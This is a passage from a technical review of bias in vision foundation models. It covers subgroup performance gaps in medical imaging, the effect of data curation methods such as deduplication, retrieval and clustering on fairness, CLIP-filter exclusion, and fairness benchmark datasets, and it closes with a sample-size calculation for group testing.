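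Fine-tuning can also increase bias. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that gaps between age and gender groups widened after fine-tuning in every model tested except GLoRIA. The largest gender gap afterward was 12.6 points, in a version of MedCLIP. These models had already learned from medical images and reports, so the result concerns medical image-caption models, not web pretraining.

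### Subgroup gaps in medical models

Of the uses with much evidence, medical imaging is the most sensitive, because a missed diagnosis can be fatal. Pretrained backbones are attractive in this field because labels are expensive.

*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compared six backbones, three pretrained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three on chest X-rays. The pretraining methods included masked prediction, contrastive learning and training with labels. The team fine-tuned all six on X-rays from CheXpert, a hospital collection, and measured the gap in AUC between the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups by sex and by race. The table shows the results of combining the models of each kind, with AUC on a scale of 0 to 100.

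| Combined backbones | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | 80.4 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| Pretrained on medical images | 81.6 | 1.39 | 3.12 |

The medical backbones were more accurate overall, but their performance varied more across patient groups. All six models did worse for women. The medical ones did better for White and Asian patients, while the ones trained on ordinary photographs did better for Black patients. Khan and colleagues point to a likely reason for the medical models' pattern, which is that one of those models' pretraining sets, CheXpert, is 78% White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. Pretraining a masked autoencoder on two X-ray collections instead of only the smaller one reduced its gap by sex from 1.58 to 1.29 and its gap by race from 3.09 to 2.82.

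Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of patients of each race. The gaps by race narrowed relative to a model trained from scratch, but the photograph-trained backbones were still usually fairer than the medical ones. This is the best medical evidence that the final model inherits bias from pretraining, because every backbone was fine-tuned on the same images. It doesn't show that the remaining gaps come mainly from pretraining, as Khan and colleagues conclude, because equal numbers don't make groups equally easy to diagnose, and Bell and Sagun found that gaps can persist and even grow in balanced data.

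A backbone could produce such gaps by encoding a patient's age, sex or race, which the classifier then uses as a shortcut. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested for this information in three frozen backbones: DINOv2, which Meta trained on web images; RAD-DINO, a radiology model; and BiomedCLIP, a medical image-caption model. Linear probes on CheXpert X-rays could identify sex, race and age group from all three. For DINOv2, the AUCs were 0.98 for sex, 0.76 for race and 0.85 for age. A general-purpose model can therefore pick up these differences in X-rays, though DINOv2 was worse at diagnosis than the other two.

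Askari and Golnari then removed the demographic information that a linear classifier can read and trained new diagnostic classifiers. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom the model calls healthy, and compared each group with the largest one. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Group compared with the largest group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
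|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

Removing the information lowered AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 and clearly reduced the gaps for younger patients. The change for Black patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. For patients aged 80 and over, BiomedCLIP's gap reversed, from 2.7 points in their favor to 3.5 points against them. Askari and Golnari report these gaps only for the two medical backbones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the age or race information DINOv2 encodes leads to missed diagnoses.

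The amount of demographic information in a model's features is a poor guide to the size of the performance gaps between groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on top of a frozen RAD-DINO, using more than 330,000 X-rays from another hospital collection, MIMIC-CXR. The most complex, which combined features from several layers, raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855 and also made race easiest to identify. It narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others. Using only early layers made race hardest to identify but produced some of the largest gaps. This is consistent with Askari and Golnari, because information about race or age affects a diagnosis only if the classifier uses it.

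The number of labeled examples can matter more than the backbone. In *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound, a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet and then on 904,170 retinal photographs, to detect diabetic eye disease in Brazilian patients. The retinal pretraining set did not represent Brazil. The gaps are the differences in AUC points between the best and worst groups.

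| Share of training pictures used | AUC | Gap by gender | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.7 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 86.5 | 0.6 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 81.3 | 0.2 | 13.9 |
| 25% | 68.9 | 0.03 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 53.6 | 2.4 | 8.8 |

A network of the same design trained from scratch on all the pictures had an AUC of only 65.3 and larger gaps, 11.8 points by gender and 22.3 by age. But pretraining's advantage for age groups shrank or disappeared with fewer labels. The small age gap in the last row is not reassuring, because an AUC of 53.6 is close to guessing for everybody. The set has only 1,416 pictures, and more than half come from patients aged 51 to 75, so the scores for the other age groups are based on few patients and could easily change with another sample.

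A weak model can also look fair on X-rays. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) describes DINOv2 as the least biased model in its comparison, with no significant gap between any subgroups, but DINOv2 also had the lowest median score.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) tested a frozen DINOv3 on eight kinds of skin condition. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each condition equal weight, was 0.47 on familiar data and 0.31 on a collection gathered in a different way. The gap between the best and worst groups of skin tones was 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.31. Across the models tested, the skin-tone gap was smaller than the drop between collections and did not always favor the same group. For DINOv3 alone, the gap and the drop were about equal. Because the gap is the highest group score minus the lowest, chance variation would produce some gap even if skin tone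 made no difference.

Developers of specialized skin models report better results. *DermINO* (2025) describes steady accuracy across all six Fitzpatrick skin types and both genders. It also notes that some competing models did fairly well on intermediate skin types without training on Asian or darker-skinned patients.

### Web pretraining or hospital data?

None of these medical studies isolates the effect of the web source. DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ from the medical backbones in method, size and kind of image, and Khan and colleagues' photograph-trained models all used ImageNet. Researchers would have to pretrain one copy of a network on, say, Instagram pictures and another on Flickr pictures, fine-tune both on the same hospital data, and compare the performance gaps between patient groups.

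There is better evidence that hospital data matter. Askari and Golnari also tested BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO on X-rays from a second source, the US National Institutes of Health. The gaps there were mostly small, and patients aged 60 to 80 had less underdiagnosis than the reference group, aged 40 to 60. The backbones were the same, so the change in pattern must come from the patients, the labels or the classifiers trained on them. Labels are a plausible cause, because software extracts many of them from radiologists' reports, and Gupta and colleagues, like others, counted uncertain findings as negative. If doctors express uncertainty more often about some groups of patients, a model will learn to miss more disease in those groups, whatever its backbone.

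Some gaps between groups appear only when a shared threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two age groups, so its AUC is the same in both, but it scores everyone in the younger group 0.1 lower. With a shared threshold of 0.5, a sick older patient who scores 0.55 is diagnosed, while a similar younger patient scores 0.45 and is not diagnosed. A lower threshold for younger patients would remove this gap without any change to the backbone. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to the shared threshold. Khan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues compared AUCs, which can't detect this kind of gap, while Askari and Golnari measured missed diagnoses at fixed thresholds.

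The clearest sign that the web source affects medical results is a difference between kinds of image, not between groups of patients. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found DINOv3 strong on several medical tasks but poor on microscope slides of tissue, electron microscopy and PET scans, which show metabolic activity. It suggests that DINOv3 learned about objects and their shapes from Instagram pictures, whereas these three kinds of image depend on fine texture or on patterns not found in photographs. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper did not compare DINOv3 with a version trained on other pictures.

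## Curating the image collection

Before training a backbone, a developer can change the collection by deleting images, selecting some over others or adding new ones. Developers usually judge these changes by average accuracy, so there is much better evidence that curation improves accuracy than that it makes models fairer.

### Removing near-duplicates

A web crawl contains many copies of the same picture, such as a product photo that hundreds of shops use. The copies waste computation and give that picture extra weight in training. For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) ran a copy detector over their web images and removed near-duplicates, along with any images that matched their test pictures.

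Semantic deduplication also discards different photographs of much the same thing. A widely used method, SemDeDup, clusters images using embeddings from an existing model, because comparing every pair in LAION-400M would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. Within each cluster, it finds groups of images that are more similar than a set threshold and keeps only the image in each group that is farthest from the cluster's center. Its developers found that models trained on half of LAION-400M performed within 0.5% of models trained on all of it.

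In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues tested how removing duplicates affects bias. They trained one CLIP model on the 375 million LAION-400M pairs still online, another on the half that SemDeDup kept, and a third on a half chosen with their own rule, FairDeDup. Their rule differs from SemDeDup only in which image it keeps from each group of duplicates.

FairDeDup starts from 110 written descriptions of people that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each cluster of images, it tracks the average similarity between the images it has kept and each description. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image most similar to the description with the lowest average. If most of the images kept from a cluster of doctors show men, the next one will tend to show a woman. Each cluster has its own averages, so keeping more female nurses can't make up for a shortage of female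 doctors.

The team tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers labeled 52 kinds of people, such as those in particular occupations. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model recognized one group than another. The "largest" rows give the kind of person with the widest gap.

| Groups compared | All images | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
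| Masculine and feminine appearance, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger, largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Middle-aged and older, largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

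SemDeDup widened the gender gaps, narrowed the age gaps and had mixed effects on skin tone. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Checking only ImageNet would have missed these changes, because top-five accuracy was 89.9% with all the images and 89.7% with the half kept by either method.

The average gaps changed by only about a point, and some of those changes could be chance because only one model was trained on each dataset. The largest gaps changed more, but each depends on a single kind of person, with as few as 25 examples in a group. Each model made 16 passes through its own data, so the two deduplicated models trained for about half as many steps as the model without deduplication. This doesn't affect the comparison between SemDeDup and FairDeDup, which is more reliable than the comparisons with the third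 model.

A search test gave similar results for gender. In the top 1,000 faces returned for prompts such as "a photo of a smart person", the over-represented gender's share exceeded its share of the test set by roughly 13% when the model was trained on the full data, 17% after SemDeDup and 13% after FairDeDup. For age groups, FairDeDup was worse than both, with an excess of about 34%, compared with 27% for the full data.

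Deduplication can change these gaps by changing who remains in the data. When Slyman and colleagues deduplicated FACET, the share of people who did not look masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and to 32.3% with FairDeDup. The shares of minority skin tones and age groups also fell slightly. These drops were consistent over ten repetitions but small, and they don't explain why SemDeDup discards more minority images.

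One possible cause is the embedding model. If it was trained on few images of charcoal stoves, it might give them all similar embeddings, and ten different stoves would then count as copies of one. Copy detection, as used for DINOv2, should carry less of this risk because it looks for copies of the same picture, not pictures of the same subject. Slyman and colleagues warn that the embedding model's biases carry over into the selection. FairDeDup can't fully correct this, partly because it works inside clusters. If male and female dancers are in separate clusters, FairDeDup has little to balance in either.

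All of these results come from image-caption models. An image-only version could use sets of example pictures instead of text descriptions, but the experiment did not include one.

### Retrieving images that resemble a trusted set

Deduplication removes redundant images but doesn't select which subjects to include. To select subjects for DINOv2, Meta used retrieval, adding web images that looked like those in existing research datasets, called seed sets. These included the full ImageNet, its 1,000-category subset, a collection of landmarks and several sets of fine-grained categories.

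Oquab and colleagues began with 1.2 billion images from a public web crawl. They computed image embeddings with a self-supervised model trained on the full ImageNet. For each image in a large seed set, they typically took the four most similar web images. Taking many more retrieved the same web images repeatedly. For small seed sets, they sampled from the clusters that contained the seed images. The final collection had 142 million images.

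To measure the effect, they trained the same large network for the same number of steps, once on this collection and once on 142 million random images from the same crawl. Accuracy on ImageNet was 85.8% with the retrieved images and 83.3% with the random ones. The gap was much larger on iNaturalist 2018, a species test (82.3% against 68.0%), even though that dataset was not among the seeds. Accuracy on scenes was nearly equal (67.6% against 67.2%). The random images were slightly better for outlining the objects and surfaces in a scene (48.5 against 47.7).

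The comparison has no results for groups of people or places. Such results would be useful because a web image can enter the collection only if it resembles a seed image. Retrieving four neighbors for each of the 14 million pictures in the full ImageNet could add at most 57 million images, or two-fifths of the collection. The embedding model used to judge resemblance was also trained on ImageNet. A photograph of a charcoal stove would therefore get in only if ImageNet had something like it, or if the model confused it with something ImageNet had.

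Retrieval could also add more images of neglected subjects, because the developer chooses the seed images. Photographs from poorer homes would make useful seeds if the crawl contained similar pictures and the embedding model could recognize them.

### Clustering and even sampling

DINOv3 kept retrieval but added a method that needs no seeds, proposed in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024). The method sorts a large pool of images into clusters, then samples the clusters as evenly as possible. In the paper's experiments on web images, satellite images and text, models trained on data curated this way beat those trained on uncurated data and matched or beat those trained on manually curated data.

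K-means creates more clusters where images are dense. After a single round of clustering, a subject with millions of pictures would have many clusters, and sampling evenly across clusters would still favor it. The method therefore clusters the cluster centers, then the centers of those clusters, and so on. Each round spreads the clusters more evenly over the embedding space. Siméoni and colleagues used five levels for DINOv3, with 200 million clusters at the lowest level and 25,000 at the highest.

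Sampling then runs from the top down. To draw N images from clusters of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, the program looks for the number n that brings this sum as close as possible to N:

Σᵢ min(n, sᵢ)

Each cluster supplies n images, or all its images if it has fewer than n. Suppose that 10,000 stove pictures form three clusters, with 9,000 steel ranges, 900 camping stoves and 100 charcoal stoves. For a sample of 1,000 pictures, n is 450, which gives 450 ranges, 450 camping stoves and all 100 charcoal stoves. The charcoal share rises from 1% to 10%. Larger samples are less balanced because the small clusters run out. For a sample of 3,000, n is 2,000, and the charcoal share is only 3.3%.

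DINOv3 sampled 1,689 million images from a pool of 17 billion, about a tenth of the pool and about 68,000 images per top-level cluster. Any top-level cluster smaller than that would have run out of images. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 350 million small squares cut from microscope slides, and the smallest clusters ran out in every sample larger than 1% of the data.

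### What the DINOv3 comparison shows

Siméoni and colleagues compared four sets of training images, using a shorter training run of 200,000 steps for each. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which is a score for how well a model finds other pictures of the same Paris landmark. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

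| Training images | ImageNet (linear probe) | ObjectNet | Species (iNaturalist 2021) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Instagram pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustered | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture of clustered, retrieved and research data | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The gains are largest for species and landmarks, probably because a random sample of Instagram has few pictures of each one. Training for 200,000 steps at the usual batch size of 4,096 uses about 820 million images, fewer than the clustered set holds, so the clustered model beat the raw one because of which images it trained on, not how many.

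Clustering helped more than retrieval on household objects, the test closest to the charity's app. This would be expected if the seed sets had few images of such objects in ordinary homes, but the gain over raw data was only two points. The mixture includes ImageNet, which may explain part of its lead on the ImageNet test.

None of the four columns shows accuracy by income, region, gender or skin tone. The finished DINOv3 model's Dollar Street score doesn't isolate the effect of curation. Running the same test on the four short-run models would show whether clustering or retrieval improves accuracy on images from poorer homes.

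### Balanced over what?

Siméoni and colleagues write that their clustered set guarantees "balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web". The claim is too strong because the images came from public Instagram posts, not the whole web. Sampling can't make a subject common if Instagram users rarely post it, or add one they never post.

The "concepts" used for balancing are clusters of DINOv2 embeddings. If DINOv2 embedded 100 pictures of charcoal stoves apart from other images, they might get their own cluster and be kept at a much higher rate than under random sampling. If it embedded them among 5,000 pictures of garden pots, drawing 450 images from that cluster would keep about nine of the stove pictures. Randomly sampling one picture in ten would keep about as many, so the balancing would not help.

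The embeddings also determine how many clusters a subject gets. The method spreads clusters evenly over the embedding space, so a subject whose images DINOv2 spreads widely gets more clusters, and so more of the sample, than one whose images it places close together. DINOv2 learned from images that resembled ImageNet and other seed sets, as measured by a model trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's choice of subjects may therefore affect DINOv3 through its clusters as well as through the ImageNet batches in its training.

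This effect is possible but has not been measured. DINOv2 recognizes many things that ImageNet doesn't name, and even a flawed set of clusters could be better balanced than uncurated Instagram images. Assigning pictures of known origin to the clusters would help measure the effect. If photographs of stoves from rich homes fell into 30 clusters and those from poor homes into two, the sample would favor rich homes.

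The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) recommends clustering because, unlike other kinds of balancing, it needs no information about patients' sex or race, which hospitals often can't share for legal or ethical reasons. But a developer still needs this information for at least a sample of patients to check whether the balanced set represents patients any better.

Balancing the images may also help little if the batches are unbalanced. In the pathology experiment, Chen and colleagues used DINOv2's method to train the same network on all 350 million squares and on a tenth of them selected by clustering. On tests of small tissue regions, the average score was 79.9 with all the data and 79.8 with the selected tenth. On whole slides, the average fell from 82.6 to 81.5. When the team also filled every batch with equal numbers of squares from each top-level cluster,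 the scores rose to 82.0 on small regions and 83.3 on whole slides.

That fits the theory that objectives with equal-sized clusters work poorly on unbalanced batches. Squares of breast, colon and lung tissue made up a smaller share of the clustered tenth than of the full data, although those tissues dominated the tests. Reducing a subject's share therefore need not reduce accuracy on it if the remaining pictures are varied. The results are reported by tissue and task, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell for any group of patients.

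### Filters that exclude some groups more than others

Most curation pipelines also filter images automatically, which can make a collection less balanced. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the CLIP filter, which discards images that don't match their text and was used to build LAION and DataComp. They applied it to 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool and kept the 30% that matched best, as DataComp's developers had.

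In a sample of image-text pairs, 35.5% had English text, and 48% of those passed the filter. With an overall pass rate of 30%, English pairs would make up about 57% of those kept. Pairs passed less often if the image came from a website with a non-Western country domain or if the text included words such as "lesbian" or "transgender".

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 images and studied the 11,000 or so that showed exactly one face. The software labeled about 41% of those faces female before filtering and 38% after. Older women and younger men passed the filter less often than others. The researchers call this exclusion amplification because groups that already have fewer images lose a larger share of them.

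The pattern didn't hold for every group. Pictures of people the team labeled Black passed the filter more often than pictures of those labeled White, and pictures of those labeled Asian passed least often. The team assigned labels by comparing CLIP's embeddings with a reference set of faces, so the labels reflect CLIP's associations, not how people describe themselves. The differences may also come from the websites. If descriptions are careful on stock photo sites but not on family blogs, the filter will favor people who appear in stock photos.

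For image-only training, this filter discards images because of their captions, which the model won't use. A clear photograph of an Indonesian kitchen can fail because CLIP, which was trained on English text, can't match it to its Indonesian description. A developer who plans to drop the captions should choose images before the caption filter is applied. The audit doesn't show how the filter affects a trained model, but in image-caption models, a filter of this kind improved scores on Western tests and worsened them on Dollar Street and GeoDE.

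Web crawls still need some filtering because they contain illegal and sexually explicit material. Oquab and colleagues removed explicit images from the DINOv2 pool. Hong and colleagues found that DataComp's filter for explicit content missed a lot of it. They warn that the filter may also remove some groups more than others, but they did not measure this. A developer could check by recording pass rates by country and language at each filtering step.

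### ImageNet's people and their faces

ImageNet's makers removed most of its categories of people by hand. *Towards Fairer Datasets*, their paper on the clean-up, also proposes balancing the categories that remain. Annotators label the perceived gender, skin color and age of the people shown, and a program drops pictures from the larger groups until a category has the mix a user wants. This leaves fewer images. For example, a category with 80 men and 20 women shrinks to 40 pictures if the user wants equal numbers of each.

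The clean-up probably matters less for self-supervised models than for models trained with labels. Only three of the 1,000 categories in the usual subset are kinds of people (baseball player, groom and scuba diver), so most people in it appear in pictures of something else. Changing the categories of people does not affect those pictures. In the closest experiment, by Asano and colleagues, leaving people out of ImageNet altogether barely changed how well a fine-tuned model detected them on average.

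Developers blur faces mainly to protect privacy. The DINOv2 team, for example, blurred identifiable faces in its web images. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet and trained standard networks with labels. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, and the features worked about as well on other tasks, including recognizing facial attributes. Blurring therefore reduces performance only slightly on average, at least in models trained with labels.

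The effect of face blurring on bias is less clear. Blurring hides skin tone and facial features but leaves clothes, posture and surroundings, so a model could still link women with kitchens. Face detection software can also be biased, as Hong and colleagues note. If a detector misses darker faces more often, more of those faces stay visible, giving people with darker skin less privacy.

### Paying people for new photographs

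Selecting images from an existing pool can't add what the pool lacks. For GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues paid people in six regions for new pictures. The final dataset has 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object and cost $1.08 per image, or about $67,000, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection the size of DINOv3's clustered set would cost about $1.8 billion. Paid collection is therefore realistic for a test set, a fine-tuning set or seeds for retrieval, but not for a whole pretraining set.

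To measure the benefit, the team froze a ResNet-50 that had trained on PASS with SwAV and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. One version of the classifier learned from 38,353 ImageNet pictures. For the other, the team replaced 29,820 of those with GeoDE pictures, so the number of images stayed the same. These are the percentages of new GeoDE pictures that each version recognized:

| Classifier's training images | Africa | East Asia | Americas | Europe | Average of six regions |
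|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet and GeoDE | 86.7 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 87.8 |

The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3. Much of the overall gain comes from training on pictures in the same style as the test pictures, though, because the same process produced both. On Dollar Street, a collection by other photographers, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 19% to 36% for cleaning equipment, but fell from 89% to 85% for stoves and from 76% to 68% for dustbins. More diverse training images can make a classifier worse at particular objects, including the one the charity might care about most.

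Part of the reason may be that photographers were told to take well-lit pictures of a single, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Gustafson and colleagues linked dark lighting and partly hidden objects, among other conditions, to errors in poorer homes, so a classifier trained on GeoDE learns from pictures that largely lack these conditions. Photographers also needed a phone that could run the collection company's app, and most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

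The team also tested how much the style of a collection matters. A classifier trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures of 13 kinds of object was as accurate on Dollar Street as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE pictures. On the GeoDE test, training on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures gave lower accuracy than training on 250 from GeoDE. A charity that can photograph the homes where people will use its app may therefore need far fewer pictures than one that relies on somebody else's diverse collection.

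In these tests, new images changed the classifier but not the backbone. Ramaswamy and colleagues report similar results when they fine-tuned a network or trained one from scratch, but both methods used labels. To help a self-supervised backbone, a developer could use GeoDE pictures as seeds to find similar web images. Finding four for each would yield up to about 250,000 images, a tiny share of a billion-image collection, so the developer would probably have to repeat them often in training.

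### Whether more images of a group help that group

Most of these methods assume that a model improves on a group when the group's share of the data rises. Two recent studies tested this assumption, though neither pretrained on web images. One of them, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), started with 1,000 intensive-care records from one source and added records from others, sometimes from only one group of patients. The number of records available for a group did not predict how adding them would change accuracy for that group. How much the added records evened out the group sizes was also a poor predictor.

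Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and recording habits, so adding a thousand records from another hospital may cause a model to learn the wrong pattern. Web sources also differ, and GeoDE's lower score on Dollar Street stoves may be an example.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) notes that some studies find balancing helps, while others find it does nothing or does harm. It proposes predicting the effect from how far apart the groups lie in a model's embeddings, and applies the idea to fine-tuning two image-caption models. For example, if stoves from rich and poor homes have similar embeddings, a classifier trained on one group will work on the other, and the mix matters little. If the embeddings are far apart, the classifier needs labeled examples from both groups.

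Before paying for more photographs, the charity could embed a few dozen pictures of each kind of stove with the backbone it plans to use. It could then spend its budget on the kinds whose embeddings are farthest from those of the pictures it already has.

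## Checks before use in sensitive settings

A skin clinic that uses a web-trained backbone to flag suspicious moles in photographs has far more at stake than the charity with the stove app, because a missed cancer can kill. An employer that sorts applications or a bank that checks customers' identities by photograph can also do serious harm.

A team in this position can work through six steps: read the documentation, define the groups and errors that matter, test the backbone, fine-tune it on representative data, test the finished system by group, and monitor it in use. The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, none of which tested the whole sequence.

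### Reading the documentation

In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about how they collected it and what it lacks. A model card does the same for a trained model. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) is a good example, covering a set of test photographs made by Sony AI. It lists who could not take part, including minors and residents of mainland China or four US states. Participants also had to pass a short English test. The set has too many younger adults and too few older people and people with lighter skin, so a developer who reads the datasheet knows which groups need extra test pictures.

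Developers of web-trained backbones rarely give this much detail. Meta has explained how it selected DINOv3's Instagram images, but outsiders can't look up how many of them show older people or dark skin. The clinic can still check which platforms and countries the images came from, which filters and seed datasets the developers used, and whether the training images overlap with the planned test set.

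These answers help a team decide what to test, but they don't predict the results. SEER's developers left out images from the European Union, for example, and the model still did best on European homes.

### Defining the groups and errors that matter

The clinic's worst error is a missed cancer, while a false alarm causes the patient some worry and perhaps leads to a biopsy. A bank that compares a selfie with a passport photo can lock out a real customer or let in an impostor. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, so the team needs to measure each separately.

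A team should also choose its measure and the largest gap it will accept before it sees any results. On Dollar Street, the gap in error rates between rich and poor homes shrank from one Meta model to the next while the ratio of those rates mostly grew, so a team that chose afterward could pick whichever measure looked better.

The groups should reflect the people who will use the system, including combinations of traits. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested models for eight tasks on FHIBE, the Sony set, and found the largest performance gaps between groups defined by a combination of pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. The worst-served group also changed with the model. Among people who use "he", one face detector did worst on those of African ancestry with fairly light skin, and another on those of European ancestry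 with a medium skin tone. The clinic therefore can't copy a list of vulnerable groups from a study of a different model.

Some accuracy gaps follow visible features more closely than group membership. Xiang and colleagues traced part of one face detector's lower accuracy for men to baldness. Three face verification models were less accurate for women, apparently because women's hairstyles varied more between pictures. A bank that knows this can make its model more robust to changes in hairstyle, which may help more than collecting more pictures of women.

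### Test sets made for the purpose

The clinic can test a backbone by freezing it, training a linear probe on some of the clinic's own labeled photographs, and comparing errors across groups on the rest. This takes little enough compute to repeat for several backbones. Public test sets are available for tasks that involve recognizing or locating people.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) uses about 32,000 pictures from SA-1B, a large collection that Meta built to train models to outline objects. Trained annotators in six countries drew boxes around some 50,000 people and labeled each with one or two of 52 categories, such as nurse or guitarist. They also recorded perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone, along with details such as hair type and lighting. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on a ten-step scale.

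Gustafson and colleagues found that a standard person detector missed more people with the darkest skin tone than with the lightest, and that the gap grew when the detector had to place its box more precisely. When the box only had to match the annotator's loosely, the detector found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. When the match had to be close, it found 85.0% and 80.4%. The larger gap might not matter for counting people in a room, but it could matter for a system that crops each person out before analyzing the picture.

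*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries. Participants reported their own age, gender and disabilities, among other things. Meta AI (2023) intends the dataset mainly for assessing models that are already trained.

FHIBE has the most careful consent process of the three sets. Its participants signed forms that explained how others would use their pictures, and they can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Sony's team also used an image generator to paint over bystanders, then checked every picture by hand.

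| | FACET | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 32,000 images | 26,467 videos | 10,318 images |
| People | About 50,000 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Consent from the people shown | No | Yes | Yes, and they can withdraw it |
| Source of most group labels | Annotators | Participants | Participants |
| Share from Africa | 2.8% | 0% | 44.7% |
| Share from Asia and Oceania | 36.2% | 49.8% | 40.6% |
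| Share from Europe | 49.8% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Share from Latin America | 3.5% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Share from North America | 7.7% | 7.7% | 6.0% |

The regional shares are Xiang and colleagues' figures, and those for FACET are estimates.

Each set has large gaps. In FACET, annotators judged 67% of the people to have stereotypically male attributes, 21% to have stereotypically female ones, and only 5% to be older than 65. Casual Conversations v2 mostly shows the head and shoulders of people facing the camera indoors, which resembles a selfie for an identity check but not a street scene. FHIBE has no one under 18, and only 0.3% of its pictures come from low-income countries. Its subjects also tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models scored higher on it than on pictures from the web.

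The sets can also give opposite results. On FHIBE, person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin, while on FACET they were more accurate for people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's detailed labels to look for the reason and found that one detector did better when more of the body was visible. Among pictures that showed most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. Part of the apparent skin-tone gap may therefore come from how people in each set posed. A team that uses only one public set could draw the wrong conclusion about its own users.

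None of the three sets contains medical images or records of hiring decisions, so they can't replace the clinic's own test. FACET's terms of use forbid training on its annotations, and Sony allows training on FHIBE only to detect or reduce bias, so neither set can supply ordinary fine-tuning data.

In the paper on Meta's fairness indicators, Goyal and colleagues write that the indicators can't cover every social effect of a vision system, and that the benchmark "should not be considered as a substitute to the study of broader impact". The underlying datasets are small, and the group definitions are open to challenge. A good score therefore doesn't validate a backbone for use in a clinic or anywhere else, and the indicators are better suited to ruling out bad candidates.

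### How many pictures a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real gap. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its system is 80% accurate for one group and 75% for another. The usual formula for the number of independent pictures per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The calculation gives

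n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The clinic therefore needs about 1,090 pictures from each group. Halving the gap to 2.5 points raises the number to about 4,200.

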